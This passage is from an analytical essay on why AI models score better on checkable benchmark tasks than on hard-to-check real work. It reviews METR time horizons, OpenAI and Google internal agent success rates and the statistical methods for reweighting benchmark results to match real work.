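In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, on 30 school competition problems without giving it the answers. The model attempted each problem several times, and the training rewarded attempts that reached its most common answer. Attempts with the same answer received slightly different rewards depending on how the model's uncertainty varied as it reasoned. Without training on either task, the version with the highest average gain improved by 1.24 points at judging whether a given solution was correct and by 0.76 points on LabBench2, a test of scientific reasoning from supplied evidence.

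Mathematics training can slightly improve a model's criticism of other work, but both tests have answer keys. Their results, like those on rare programming languages and an undisclosed game, show that learning can carry over from one checkable task to another.

Better training in programming may not fully carry over even to other kinds of programming. When Epoch AI studied whether progress had accelerated, it found no clear speed-up on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code without access to external tools. Epoch AI suggests that this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that set-up. However, it had only about a year of data from before the new training methods, so it could easily have missed a speed-up.

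Released models give mixed evidence of progress on hard-to-check work. METR's evaluation designs went from clearly below the bar to borderline in a year, and Anthropic's model gained 17 points on Epoch's tasks between two versions. But when Sarah Wang (2026) reran *TASTE* in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Astra, which is near the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, showed no ability to tell which safety proposals experts would prefer. Its score doesn't necessarily mean that it tends to choose the proposals experts like less, since a model that guesses will score below 50% about half the time.

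These trends don't isolate the effect of training on checkable tasks. Developers also train models on examples written by people and on scores from AI judges, and either may explain an improvement in designing evaluations. The lack of improvement on *TASTE* is more informative, because the newer models' training, whatever it combined, raised their benchmark scores without improving this kind of judgement.

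### Other explanations for the gap

Models may do worse on the hard-to-check tasks in these studies for reasons unrelated to checking, such as the kind of skill the tasks require. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about one to three minutes in visual computer use. Programs can check many computer-use tasks, so differences in subject alone can produce very large gaps. Poor vision may likewise have contributed as much as poor judgement to Fable 5.1's cluttered chart.

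Missing context is another possible explanation. METR designs its checkable tasks so that a person with little background can do them, and compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. Epoch's tasks require the model to gather this context itself, yet Epoch holds it to the standard of an employee who already has it. A capable person new to the project might also fail to meet that standard, so the contractor's level may be the fairer comparison. Two models reached that level on one task. Missing context and task length can't explain the results of *TASTE*, however, because everything the model has to judge is in two proposals.

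The human comparison is uncertain on checkable tasks too. METR's time estimates use only successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%, because the tasks then look harder for people. METR thinks its estimates are probably too long, since the people it hires lack the context of someone doing the work as a job. The first error would understate models' horizons and the second would overstate them, and either could change how far ahead of people the models appear on checkable work.

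A simple calculation suggests that disagreement among experts does not explain the low AI score on *TASTE*. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that the labels and a typical expert each identify it 87% of the time. If their errors are independent, the expert will agree with the labels in 0.87² + 0.13², or about 77%, of cases, which matches the human estimate. An AI model that agrees with the same labels 60% of the time must then be right about 64% of the time. Allowing for errors in the labels therefore widens the difference between the expert and the model from 17 percentage points to 23. The difference would shrink if experts tended to make the same mistakes, for instance by favouring a fashionable approach, because they would then agree with one another even when they were wrong.

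All of this evidence comes from small samples, because expert judgement is expensive. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had scores from Anthropic on 212 benchmarks but ran only a few tests of its own. One was Sunlight, a task in which the model conducts open-ended research and writes a report. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

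Evaluators may also elicit less of a model's ability on tasks that are hard to check. Before a time-horizon evaluation, METR tries the model on a small set of practice tasks and adjusts the software that gives it tools until avoidable failures are gone. Evaluators can repeat this cycle many times a day when a program marks the results, but they are likely to stop sooner when every adjustment takes more of an expert's time. METR had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for all five of its tests. Scores on judgement tasks could therefore be well below what the model would achieve with better instructions, and part of the measured gap would then reflect the evaluators' effort instead of the model's ability.

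## How models do in actual use, and whether the gap is growing

Experts can review only a few dozen tasks at a time. AI companies have records of far more, because their staff use the models every day. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published some of what those records contain. The tasks come from ordinary research, so no benchmark designer picked them for having checkable answers.

### OpenAI's and Google's records

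OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, describes how the company's research staff use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

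OpenAI followed this on November 18 with a second report, subtitled "The jagged frontier", which counts success without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, presents the 25% figure as a weakness in core software engineering. This is surprising, since programming has the highest benchmark scores and the results that are easiest to check. It suggests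 that something other than checkability, such as the size of the codebase or knowledge that only colleagues have, causes much of the difficulty in real work.

OpenAI's measure is strict in that a task doesn't count as an unassisted success if a researcher steps in, even if the agent would have finished anyway. If more than half of the successes in the longer group needed help in March, as they did over the surrounding months, the 13% unassisted rate implies a total success rate above 26%. This figure is rough because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports.

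The records also favour checkable work, even though they come from real use. In September OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a true outcome, and left out those the classifier was unsure about. This probably removed more hard-to-check tasks than checkable ones. If 70 of 100 delegated tasks had a clear outcome and the agent succeeded at 35 of them, the published rate would be 50%. If it did acceptable work on only 6 of the other 30, the rate across all 100 would be 41%. This is partial verification again, with an AI classifier as the reference standard. The classifier may also be too lenient, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

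Google is more cautious about the effect on research as a whole. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety and security report on the model of that name, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components of that work are becoming automated while people remain involved. Google's data, like OpenAI's, allow an estimate of the task length that agents handle with 80% success, which is about nine minutes.

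### What people choose to delegate

The success rates describe only tasks that researchers chose to give an agent, and those choices change as models improve. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise to 46%.

A change in the mix of delegated tasks can have a large effect on the overall success rate. Suppose researchers delegate two kinds of task, and agents succeed on 79% of the first kind and 25% of the second. If the first kind grows from 20% of delegated work to 60%, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%, even though the model hasn't improved.

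Changes in which tasks people delegate can also hide improvement. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks to agents. If researchers delegate harder tasks as soon as agents master easier ones, the success rate could stay flat while the models get much better. Grouping tasks by how long they take humans removes part of this problem, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

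OpenAI's success rates cover only the work that people delegated to agents, so they can't show how agents would do on the decisions that researchers kept for themselves. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's classification of AI research, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning was still a minimal share of that output. The share is measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models produce, and a plan needs far fewer tokens than a program, so planning may be a larger share of tasks.

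Anthropic uses a measure that covers all of its AI research and development. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, where "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The difference between the two companies' measures is easier to see as a product:

share of all work that agents complete = share delegated × success rate on delegated work

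If a company delegates 20% of its work to agents and they succeed at half of it, the agents complete 10% of all its work. If delegation then grows to 60% and the success rate stays the same, they complete 30%. OpenAI's measure would not change, while one like Anthropic's would triple. However, Anthropic's figure has its own weakness, because it relies partly on Claude's ratings of the work.

A company could test how much of a rise in success comes from better models rather than better delegation. It would save the tasks its researchers delegated in March, along with the code as it was then, and give them to October's model. The mix of tasks would be identical, so any rise in success would come from the model and its tools. The comparison would still leave out tasks that researchers did not delegate in March.

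### METR's productivity trials

OpenAI also surveyed 101 of its staff, and the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the agents. Interviewees still complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

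Such impressions may be wrong, as METR showed in a randomised trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. The tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI.

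That result concerns tools from early 2025 and is no guide to current models. The method is still useful because it measures time instead of relying on developers' impressions, and because random assignment stops them from using AI only where they expect it to help.

METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025, but reported in February 2026 that selection effects had made the results unreliable. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. By then, many developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants told METR they had held back tasks because they might have to do them without AI.

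The tasks that developers withheld were probably the ones on which AI helps most. Suppose AI halves the time for three of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other seven, saving 15% of the developer's total time. If the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial will find no saving. METR's random assignment was sound, but it applied only to the tasks that developers submitted. METR had also lowered the pay, which may have changed who volunteered. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates.

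The bias in the follow-up is therefore the opposite of the one that usually worries critics of benchmarks. A study of real work can understate what AI contributes, because people refuse to do that work without AI.

### Naam's comparison of benchmarks with use

Naam argues that the companies' records contradict forecasts based on benchmarks. He compares time horizons at 80% success, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%. For the models in use at OpenAI, the horizon estimated from benchmarks is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal work. For Google, the ratio is 41.

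The ratio's numerator is a METR time horizon estimated from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Some models have both measures, so an analyst can fit the relation between them and use it to estimate a horizon for other models. The denominator is the task length, measured in human working time, at which agents inside the company succeed 80% of the time.

Naam also gives an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on September 1, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the smaller ratios are based on the same internal horizons, the models that staff actually used had a benchmark-based horizon of between six and seven hours.

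A rough calculation shows that the twelve-minute figure is compatible with agents completing 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours. On METR's curve, the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), change by the same factor each time tasks double in length. If 2.8 hours represents the shorter group of tasks and 5.7 hours the longer one, the October odds were 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, for the shorter group and 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, for the longer one, so each doubling multiplied them by 0.63. Raising the odds from 0.85 to 4, which corresponds to an 80% success rate, requires halving the task length about 3.4 times, from 2.8 hours to 16 minutes.

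The same calculation puts the 50% horizon at about 2.2 hours. METR's 50% horizon for the best public models is 27 hours, about 12 times as long. Much of Naam's ratio therefore comes from his choice of the 80% level. That choice is still defensible, because a manager who wants to leave an agent alone with a task needs it to succeed much more than half the time.

### Objections to the comparison

In an addendum, Naam lists three objections: the index may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the others, and some of the tasks may be impossible.

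The index seems a weak basis for estimating task length, and the conversion magnifies small errors. If the horizon doubled with every four index points, the three-point difference between Epoch AI's two figures for GPT-6 Astra would change its estimated horizon by nearly 70%. But METR's direct measurements, which don't rely on the index, support Naam's ratio of 33. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. On that basis, METR's 27 hours corresponds to 5.4 hours at 80% success, which is 27 times OpenAI's internal 12 minutes.

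METR's more recent measurement also casts doubt on the 26.7-hour figure. It implies an 80% horizon only about a fifth as long, so the ratios of 133 and 177 are probably far too high.

The objection about Anthropic applies mainly to those two ratios, because they compare OpenAI's and Google's internal results with the best model from any company. Matching the models reduces OpenAI's ratio from 133 to 33, so by Naam's figures the use of weaker models accounts for a factor of four. The remaining 33 could be unrepresentative if Anthropic's models lose less of their ability in real work. Epoch AI's tests show some sign of this, as Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more than an OpenAI model with about the same index score. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's, and without such data nobody can calculate a ratio for Anthropic's models.

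Impossible tasks could explain part of the gap, because researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could do, such as finding the bug behind a result that was really due to chance. METR's suite should contain few of these, since people have completed most of its tasks. If 15% of the tasks in each of OpenAI's two groups were impossible, agents would have succeeded at 54% and 41% of the feasible ones. The rough 80% horizon would then rise from 16 minutes to about half an hour, which would halve Naam's ratio. For the gap to disappear altogether, 56% of the tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group would have to be impossible, because agents succeeded at only 35% of all tasks in that group and would need to have succeeded at 80% of the feasible ones.

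The definition of human time could matter more than any of these. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's estimates of task length might assume a researcher who knows the code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* describes a small experiment on METR's own software in which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve issues as the regular maintainers did. If OpenAI's estimates do assume an insider, the benchmark and the internal records use different units. Dividing the ratio of 33 by 5 to 18 to correct for this leaves roughly 2 to 7. The gap would be smaller, but the agents would be no more useful to OpenAI than the records indicate.

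### Messier tasks

The rest of the gap could arise because ordinary work is messier than benchmark tasks. To test this idea in the 2025 paper, METR listed 16 features that might make real work harder than its tasks, such as a limited resource the model could use up, a novel situation or a need to coordinate with others in real time. METR then gave each task one point for every feature it had.

Models did worse on messier tasks than expected from the tasks' length, and each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. But success improved at a similar rate on the messier and the cleaner tasks, and there was no sign that progress on the messier ones had stalled.

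This is the best reason to think that a benchmark's trend can be right when its level is wrong, but it covers only a narrow range of tasks. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If each additional point continued to lower success by 8 percentage points, moving from 3.2 to 9 would lower it by about 47 points, and a model that succeeded half the time would almost always fail. The relation may well not stay linear that far. Since the suite contained no tasks that messy, METR could not observe the level or the trend of performance on them.

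A messy task can still be checkable, and METR's comparison was largely between cleaner and messier checkable tasks. It also covered models only up to early 2025. If more recent training has improved models mainly at tasks that a program can grade, the trends could have diverged since then.

### Level and trend

A constant-factor error in horizon estimates would do fairly little harm to forecasts. Suppose that internal horizons are always one thirtieth of benchmark horizons, and that both double every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues measured on METR's tasks. A factor of 30 is 4.9 doublings, so internal horizons would reach any given length about a year and a half after benchmark horizons. If internal horizons grow more slowly than benchmark horizons, the delay keeps getting longer.

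Naam argues that it does grow more slowly. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon rose much less from June to October than either the benchmark extrapolations or AI 2027, a widely read forecasting scenario, would have predicted. The rough calculation from OpenAI's success rates gives the same impression, but only at 80%:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
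| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Over the same seven months, a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have grown 3.9-fold. The ratio of benchmark horizon to internal horizon would therefore have grown by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about 3 at 80%. The gap seems to have widened at both success rates, but at 50% the internal growth is close enough to METR's trend that a modest change in what researchers delegated could explain the difference.

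The 80% figure is very fragile because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had succeeded at 50% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes and its doubling time under five months. Success rates on shorter tasks would make the estimate much more stable. Naam's claim about growth is therefore weaker than the claim about the level. An error of a few percentage points in one success rate could reverse the growth claim but would still leave a large gap in the level.

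The slow growth at 80% could also reflect a real lack of reliability. Between March and October, the odds of success rose 3.6-fold on the longer tasks but only 2.9-fold on the shorter ones. Agents may fail some short tasks for reasons such as an unclear request or a missing permission. Getting better at long tasks wouldn't prevent those failures, so the 80% horizon would stay short while the 50% horizon grew.

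Progress on well-defined tasks has been speeding up, which makes a growing gap more plausible, because performance on other work would fall further behind unless it sped up too. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

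Reanalyses of METR's plot can't settle whether the gap has grown. ErnestScribbler found a stable doubling time, but only on METR's tasks, and even a very stable trend on one set of tasks may not hold on another. The study of software maintainers did measure progress over time against two standards and found it slower on the stricter one, though chance could explain the difference.

Fithian finds that short horizons are easier to multiply than long ones. If the same holds for internal work, an internal horizon of 12 minutes should grow faster than a benchmark horizon of several hours. This makes slow internal growth harder to dismiss, but it also means that a difference in doubling times does not directly measure a difference in progress.

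### The choice of scale

Even with perfect data, the answer to whether the gap is growing can depend on the scale. Consider a model and its successor a year later, with invented success rates:

| | Checkable tasks | Hard-to-check tasks | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10% | 2% | 8 points | 5.0 |
| Successor | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 1.7 |

Whether the gap between checkable and hard-to-check tasks grows depends on how it is measured. The difference in success rates grows from 8 percentage points for the first model to 20 for its successor, but the ratio of success rates falls from 5 to about 1.7. The ratio of failure rates rises, because the first model fails at hard-to-check tasks 1.09 times as often as at checkable ones (98% against 90%), and its successor 1.4 times as often (70% against 50%).

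These calculations are all correct, but they can disagree because, as Lewis argues, capability has no natural unit for measuring both gaps. Success rates, horizons and index points are all reasonable ways to order models, but each spaces models more widely in a different part of the range.

The right scale therefore depends on the purpose. A company deciding how many people it needs to redo an agent's failed work should use percentage points, because a gap in percentage points is the number of extra failures per hundred tasks. A forecaster may find it more useful to measure how long hard-to-check work takes to reach a success rate that checkable work has already reached. If the models released seven months after the first one in the table succeeded at 30% of checkable tasks, the successor reached 30% on hard-to-check tasks five months later. That delay would be the same if success were expressed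 as odds or logarithms. However, it describes only timing, since 30% success on one set of tasks may require much more ability than 30% on another.

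## Reweighting benchmark results to match real work

A benchmark score is an average in which each kind of task counts in proportion to how many such tasks the designers included. Reweighting replaces those proportions with the ones found in the work that the capability claim is about. It requires only the existing results, sorted by kind of task, and a description of that work, which is usually harder to get than the results.

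### What agent benchmarks cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compares 43 AI agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. It uses O*NET, a government database of what people do in 1,016 occupations in 23 job families. GPT-5 labelled 10,288 of the benchmark tasks with every kind of work and skill they involved. On a sample of 90 tasks, the labels from GPT-5 and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

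The benchmarks consist largely of programming. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* reports that 8,622 of the study's 19,179 matches, or 45%, are for computer and mathematical work. Management accounts for 1.4% and legal work for 0.3%, though 88% of management and 70% of legal work is digital. Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domains, which seems to mean 13 of the 23 job families. Wang and colleagues think designers chose fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify. If so, the preference for checkable tasks has also skewed the mix of occupations.

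The study's best-known figure is 7.6%, the share of US employment in computer and mathematical occupations. Its project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, gives the remaining 92.4% as the share of human employment outside programming. The 7.6% is not a share of benchmark tasks, and it does not measure how much work is checkable.

It also looks too high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026) puts the share at 3.4%. The study's own count of 5.2 million workers is also 3.4% of the 154.2 million employees in the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2025). That count would be 7.6% of a total of about 68 million, so the study may have counted only the digital part of each job, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. An evaluator using the study's weights would give programming more than twice the weight it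 has in the official figures. The official figures, however, omit the self-employed and most farm work.

### Whose work should set the weights

An economy's work can be described by total pay as well as by number of workers. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, gives both for each field. The percentages show each field's share of the three fields combined.

| | Workers | Total pay |
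|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 5.2 million (15%) | $564 billion (20%) |
| Office and administrative support | 18.2 million (53%) | $870 billion (32%) |
| Management | 11.0 million (32%) | $1,326 billion (48%) |

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of computer tasks, 60% of office tasks and 40% of management tasks. Its average success rate is about 73% with the benchmarks' mix of these fields, 57% when weighted by number of workers, and 54% when weighted by pay. In this example, replacing the benchmarks' mix with either weighting changes the average much more than switching between workers and pay.

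Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it "a mistake" to base a general benchmark on shares of GDP or on O*NET, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can profit from the most capable models. Their own benchmark, for the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 fields, including chip design, quantitative trading and law, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, make the same criticism of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, and add that many tasks are already not worth the price of a top model.

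This is a good argument for an investor who wants to know where the best models will earn money, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how much of a country's work AI could do. Law is one of the 11 fields in GDPx but employs only 0.8% of American workers, and neither weight is wrong for its purpose. The argument also depends on a revenue forecast, so the weights will be wrong even for the investor if the revenue comes from elsewhere.

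The choice of tasks can change which model looks best. In late November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% on GDPx and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, but Fable led by 17 points on a test using Epoch AI's own office work. The two tests also use different grading methods, so the mix of tasks may not explain the whole reversal.

Kan and colleagues face a similar choice within GDPx, because safety filters block some models' answers in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. They publish a second ranking without these fields and think either ranking could be called the correct one. A customer who needs the work done should count blocked answers as failures, but someone estimating what a model can do should not.

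An evaluator could also weight results to match one of two other target populations. One is the work that experts most want to delegate, from which *JobBench* draws 130 tasks across 35 occupations. The other is the work people already give to agents. The Decoder reports that software development makes up nearly half of agents' tool calls through Anthropic's public interface, so benchmarks with 45% programming seem to roughly match that population. But a score weighted by current use leaves out the work that people do themselves.

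### Post-stratification

Pollsters who have reached too many pensioners calculate the result for each age group, then average the groups according to their shares of the population. Statisticians call this post-stratification. With tasks in place of people, the formula is:

estimated success = sum over groups of (*W* × *s*)

*W* is a group's share of the target population, and *s* is the model's success rate on the benchmark tasks in that group. The calculation averages *s* across the groups, weighted by *W*, in the same way as averaging a cancer test's sensitivity over the stages of the disease.

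Suppose an evaluator sorts tasks into three grades of checkability, according to what it takes to mark them. The numbers are invented.

| What marking requires | Share of benchmark | Share of work | Success rate | Weight per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program or answer key | 80% | 30% | 70% | 0.375 |
| A written list of criteria | 15% | 40% | 50% | 2.67 |
| An expert's overall judgement | 5% | 30% | 30% | 6 |

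The benchmark's own mix gives a score of 0.8 × 70 + 0.15 × 50 + 0.05 × 30, or 65%. The work's mix gives 0.3 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.3 × 30, or 50%. Weighting each task by the number in the last column gives the same 50%. That weight is the grade's share of the work divided by its share of the benchmark, so a task that needs expert judgement counts 16 times as much as one that a program can mark.

Reweighting can also reverse a ranking. A rival model with success rates of 72%, 45% and 20% would score slightly more than 65% on the benchmark, but under 46% when those rates are weighted by the mix of tasks in the real work.

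Post-stratification assumes that the benchmark tasks in each grade are typical of the real tasks in that grade. This may well be false, since benchmark tasks tend to be less messy than ordinary work. If the model would succeed at only 10% of the real tasks that need expert judgement, its true success rate is 44%, and the corrected figure of 50% is still too high. The method also doesn't correct grading error, because it uses the success rates as the grader reported them.

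### Inverse-probability-of-selection weighting

Real tasks differ in many ways besides checkability, such as length, subject and how much background knowledge they require. Five features with three levels each would make 243 groups, more than the number of tasks in GDPval (220) or GDPx (206), so many groups would be empty. Inverse-probability-of-selection weighting avoids this by giving each task a weight of its own:

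*w*ᵢ = 1 / *π*ᵢ

estimated success = sum of (*w*ᵢ × *y*ᵢ) / sum of *w*ᵢ

Here *π*ᵢ is the probability that a task with these features ends up in the benchmark, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. If designers include one in fifty tasks of some kind, each included task counts as fifty, just as each biopsied patient with a normal scan counted as ten people.

Benchmark designers don't draw tasks from a complete list, so nobody knows *π*ᵢ. An evaluator can instead estimate the weights by mixing the benchmark's tasks with a sample of real ones and fitting a model that predicts from a task's features which source it came from. If the two samples are the same size and the predicted probability that a task came from the benchmark is *p*, its weight is (1 − *p*)/*p*. In the example, with 100 tasks from each source, a program can mark 110 tasks, 80 of which come from the benchmark.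 For these tasks, *p* is 0.727 and the weight is 0.375, as in the table.

The evaluator no longer needs to fill every group but has to trust the prediction model. The recorded features must also include everything that affects both a task's chance of being in the benchmark and the AI's chance of success. If designers avoid tasks with unclear instructions and nobody records how clear the instructions are, the weights can't correct for it.

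Cole and Stuart used this kind of weighting in 2010 to estimate what an HIV drug trial that had enrolled 1,156 Americans in 1996 implied for everyone in the United States who was infected in 2006. They estimated that the drugs' benefit would be about 12% weaker in that population. Like any such estimate, theirs depended on having measured the characteristics that affected both who joined the trial and how well the drugs worked.

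### Transportability

Pearl and Bareinboim studied when a result from one population can be carried over to another at all, a property they call transportability. Their basic formula is:

*P**(*y* | do(*x*)) = sum over *z* of *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P**(*z*)

The asterisk marks the target population, and do(*x*) means that the researchers set *x* themselves instead of observing it. For a benchmark, *x* is giving the task to a particular model, *y* is success, and *z* is the task's features. The success rate for each combination of features comes from the benchmark, and the frequency of each combination comes from the workplace.

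The arithmetic is the same as in post-stratification, but Pearl and Bareinboim add a way to decide which features *z* has to include. The researcher draws a diagram of what causes what, marks every point at which the two populations differ, and checks whether holding *z* fixed blocks every path from those points to the outcome. If it does, the model is equally likely to succeed on a benchmark task and an office task with the same features.

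Some differences between benchmarks and work fail this test whatever *z* contains. A model that saw a benchmark's answers in training, as GPT-5.2 probably did for some SWE-bench Verified tasks, does better on those tasks than it would if they had never been published. Adding features to *z* doesn't correct for this, so the evaluator needs new tasks.

Differences between models carry over from benchmarks to real work more easily than success rates do. To estimate a success rate, the features used for reweighting, *z*, must include every feature that affects success and differs in frequency between the two settings. To estimate the difference between two models, *z* needs only those that change the difference. For example, if missing background knowledge lowers both models' success rates by 20 percentage points, an evaluator who ignores it will overestimate both rates but still get the difference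 right.

### What reweighting costs in precision

After reweighting, a few tasks can determine most of the result. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted tasks that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Suppose the benchmark in the example has 100 tasks, 80 with a weight of 0.375, 15 with a weight of 2.67 and 5 with a weight of 6. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to about 298, so the effective sample size is 10,000/298, or about 34.

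The original score of 65% has a standard error of about 5 points. The corrected estimate of 50% has a standard error of about 8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 34% to 66%. More than half of the variance comes from the five tasks that need expert judgement. Each of them moves the estimate by 6 points, while a task that a program can mark moves it by less than 0.4 points.

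Adding 25 tasks that need expert judgement would reduce the standard error from 8.2 points to 5.9, while adding 25 that a program can mark would reduce it only to 8.1. A benchmark with thousands of tasks can therefore still give a poor estimate for ordinary work.

Analysts sometimes cap large weights to make an estimate steadier. Here a cap would reduce the influence of the hard-to-check tasks, which the correction is meant to count more heavily, and move the estimate back towards 65%.

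### When a kind of task is missing

All these methods require overlap, meaning every kind of task in the target population also appears in the tested sample. The estimate becomes unreliable well before overlap fails completely. If the benchmark had 80 tasks that a program could mark, 19 with written criteria and only one that needed expert judgement, that last task would have a weight of 30, and the effective sample size would be about 10.

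With no such task, the weight would be 30% divided by zero. The other two grades would still contribute 21 and 20 points to true success, for a total of 41, but the benchmark would contain no information about the remaining 30% of the work, and no choice of weights could supply it.

This problem is easy to overlook because an analyst can drop the empty group and rescale the others to add up to 100%. The estimate is then (0.3 × 70 + 0.4 × 50) / 0.7, or 59%, which is correct for the 70% of work that the benchmark covers but 9 points too high for all of the work. It also looks more trustworthy than the original 65% because someone has corrected it.

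Overlap can also fail within groups that look well covered. Statistics on occupations are easy to find and statistics on checkability are not, so evaluators will be tempted to reweight by occupation alone. Here is an invented example in which every benchmark task is checkable:

| | Programming | Management |
|---|---|---|
| Share of benchmark | 90% | 10% |
| Share of real work | 30% | 70% |
| Checkable share of real work | 50% | 20% |
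| Success on checkable tasks | 80% | 60% |
| Success on hard-to-check tasks | 50% | 30% |

The benchmark score is 78%. Reweighting by occupation, with 30% of the weight on programming and 70% on management, lowers it to 66% (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60). But true success is 65% in programming and 36% in management, or about 45% overall. Reweighting therefore removes 12 of the 33 points of error. The rest remains because the benchmark's management tasks represent only the fifth of a manager's work that can be checked.

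Occupational weights can even increase the error. If the benchmark's few management tasks were simple and the model got them right 95% of the time, reweighting would raise its score from 81.5% to 90.5%.

Wang and colleagues' data show that this concern is realistic. They distinguish tasks that are relevant to an occupation from tasks that are representative of it, and find that many benchmarks contain simplified versions of the work. About 27% of the tasks required only one skill. The benchmarks concentrated on getting information and working with computers, and largely left out interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs. So an evaluator could give management the correct weight and still have almost no tasks that involve managing people.

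### Rating tasks for checkability

To reweight by checkability, an evaluator needs a rating for each benchmark task and for each task in a sample of real work. People can supply these ratings, but language models are cheaper. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate the parts of a reasoning benchmark by how easily their answers could be verified. They were studying whether models improve an answer when asked to review it, and the gains were larger on the parts rated easier to verify (correlation 0.65).

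The ratings therefore capture something that affects how models perform. But Stav and colleagues warn that the ratings may reflect the judging models' preferences, and they treat the results as only indicative. The benchmark's questions also have definite answers, so the study doesn't show whether models can rate a legal strategy or a personnel decision on the same scale.

The effect of rating errors depends on where they occur. If the raters in the three-grade example put a quarter of the real tasks that need expert judgement into the middle grade, the estimate rises from 50% to 51.5%, which is small beside a standard error of 8 points. If they instead label 4 of the benchmark's 80 program-marked tasks as needing expert judgement, the expert-judgement group grows to nine tasks, its average success rate rises from 30% to 48%, and the estimate rises to 55%. Human reviewers should therefore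 concentrate on the few benchmark tasks that the raters place in the expert-judgement group.

### Writing new tasks for the gaps

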